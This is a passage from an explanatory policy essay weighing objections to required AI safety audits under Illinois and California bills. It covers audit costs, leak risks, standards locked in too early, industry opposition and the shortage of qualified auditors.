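Cost is the least persuasive objection the largest companies can make to an audit. A $1 million level 2 audit would take 0.2 percent of the revenue of a developer earning $500 million a year, and 0.005 percent for one earning $20 billion. The maximum fine for a first violation in Illinois is also $1 million, so a company that considered only the fine would have little financial reason to pay for a thorough audit rather than a cheap one. Audits also take staff time and create a risk of leaks. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators working on site may see valuable secrets by accident, and suggest supervising them, limiting what they can take away and keeping them apart from unrelated work.

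Locking in early practice is a more serious concern. If auditors certify today's tests, companies may keep running them after they stop being informative, and a new method could look like a departure from the standard. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed SB 813 and AB 1405 partly because national and international standards are still developing. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that a seven-person commission could know enough about every industry that uses AI. The June version of SB 813 addressed the Alliance's concern by requiring the commission to review its standards at least once a year, though yearly reviews have a poor record. Standards that specify what an audit must establish, but let the auditor choose the test, would probably stay useful longer.

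The AI auditing field is unlikely to mature until somebody needs audits, which is a problem with waiting for mature standards. In opposing AB 1405, the Chamber and three technology groups called the field "virtually non-existent" and said auditors needed certification, independence and clear standards. The bill was meant to provide most of these, though the groups had reasons to dislike its details.

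The shortage of qualified auditors is the hardest objection to answer. Johnson (2026) reports in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California is already struggling with evaluators' conflicts of interest and the difficulty of auditing a technology with so many uses. The number of auditors needed looks manageable if a law covers only the largest developers. If there were eight, and each yearly audit took ten specialists four months, the work would total 320 person-months a year, or about 27 full-time jobs. But many of the people qualified to do it already work for the developers, and requiring a 12-month gap between jobs would keep some of them out when they are most needed. Illinois's audit requirement also starts a year before California has to have its registry of auditors.

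The November recommendations would make the shortage much worse if they required equally deep reviews of every AI company. Reviewers with hundreds of clients would have to rely on templates and company statements, as American food inspectors did when they could visit each fish processor only about once a year. California could avoid this by reserving the deepest reviews for the few companies whose models could cause a catastrophe and using simpler checks for the rest.
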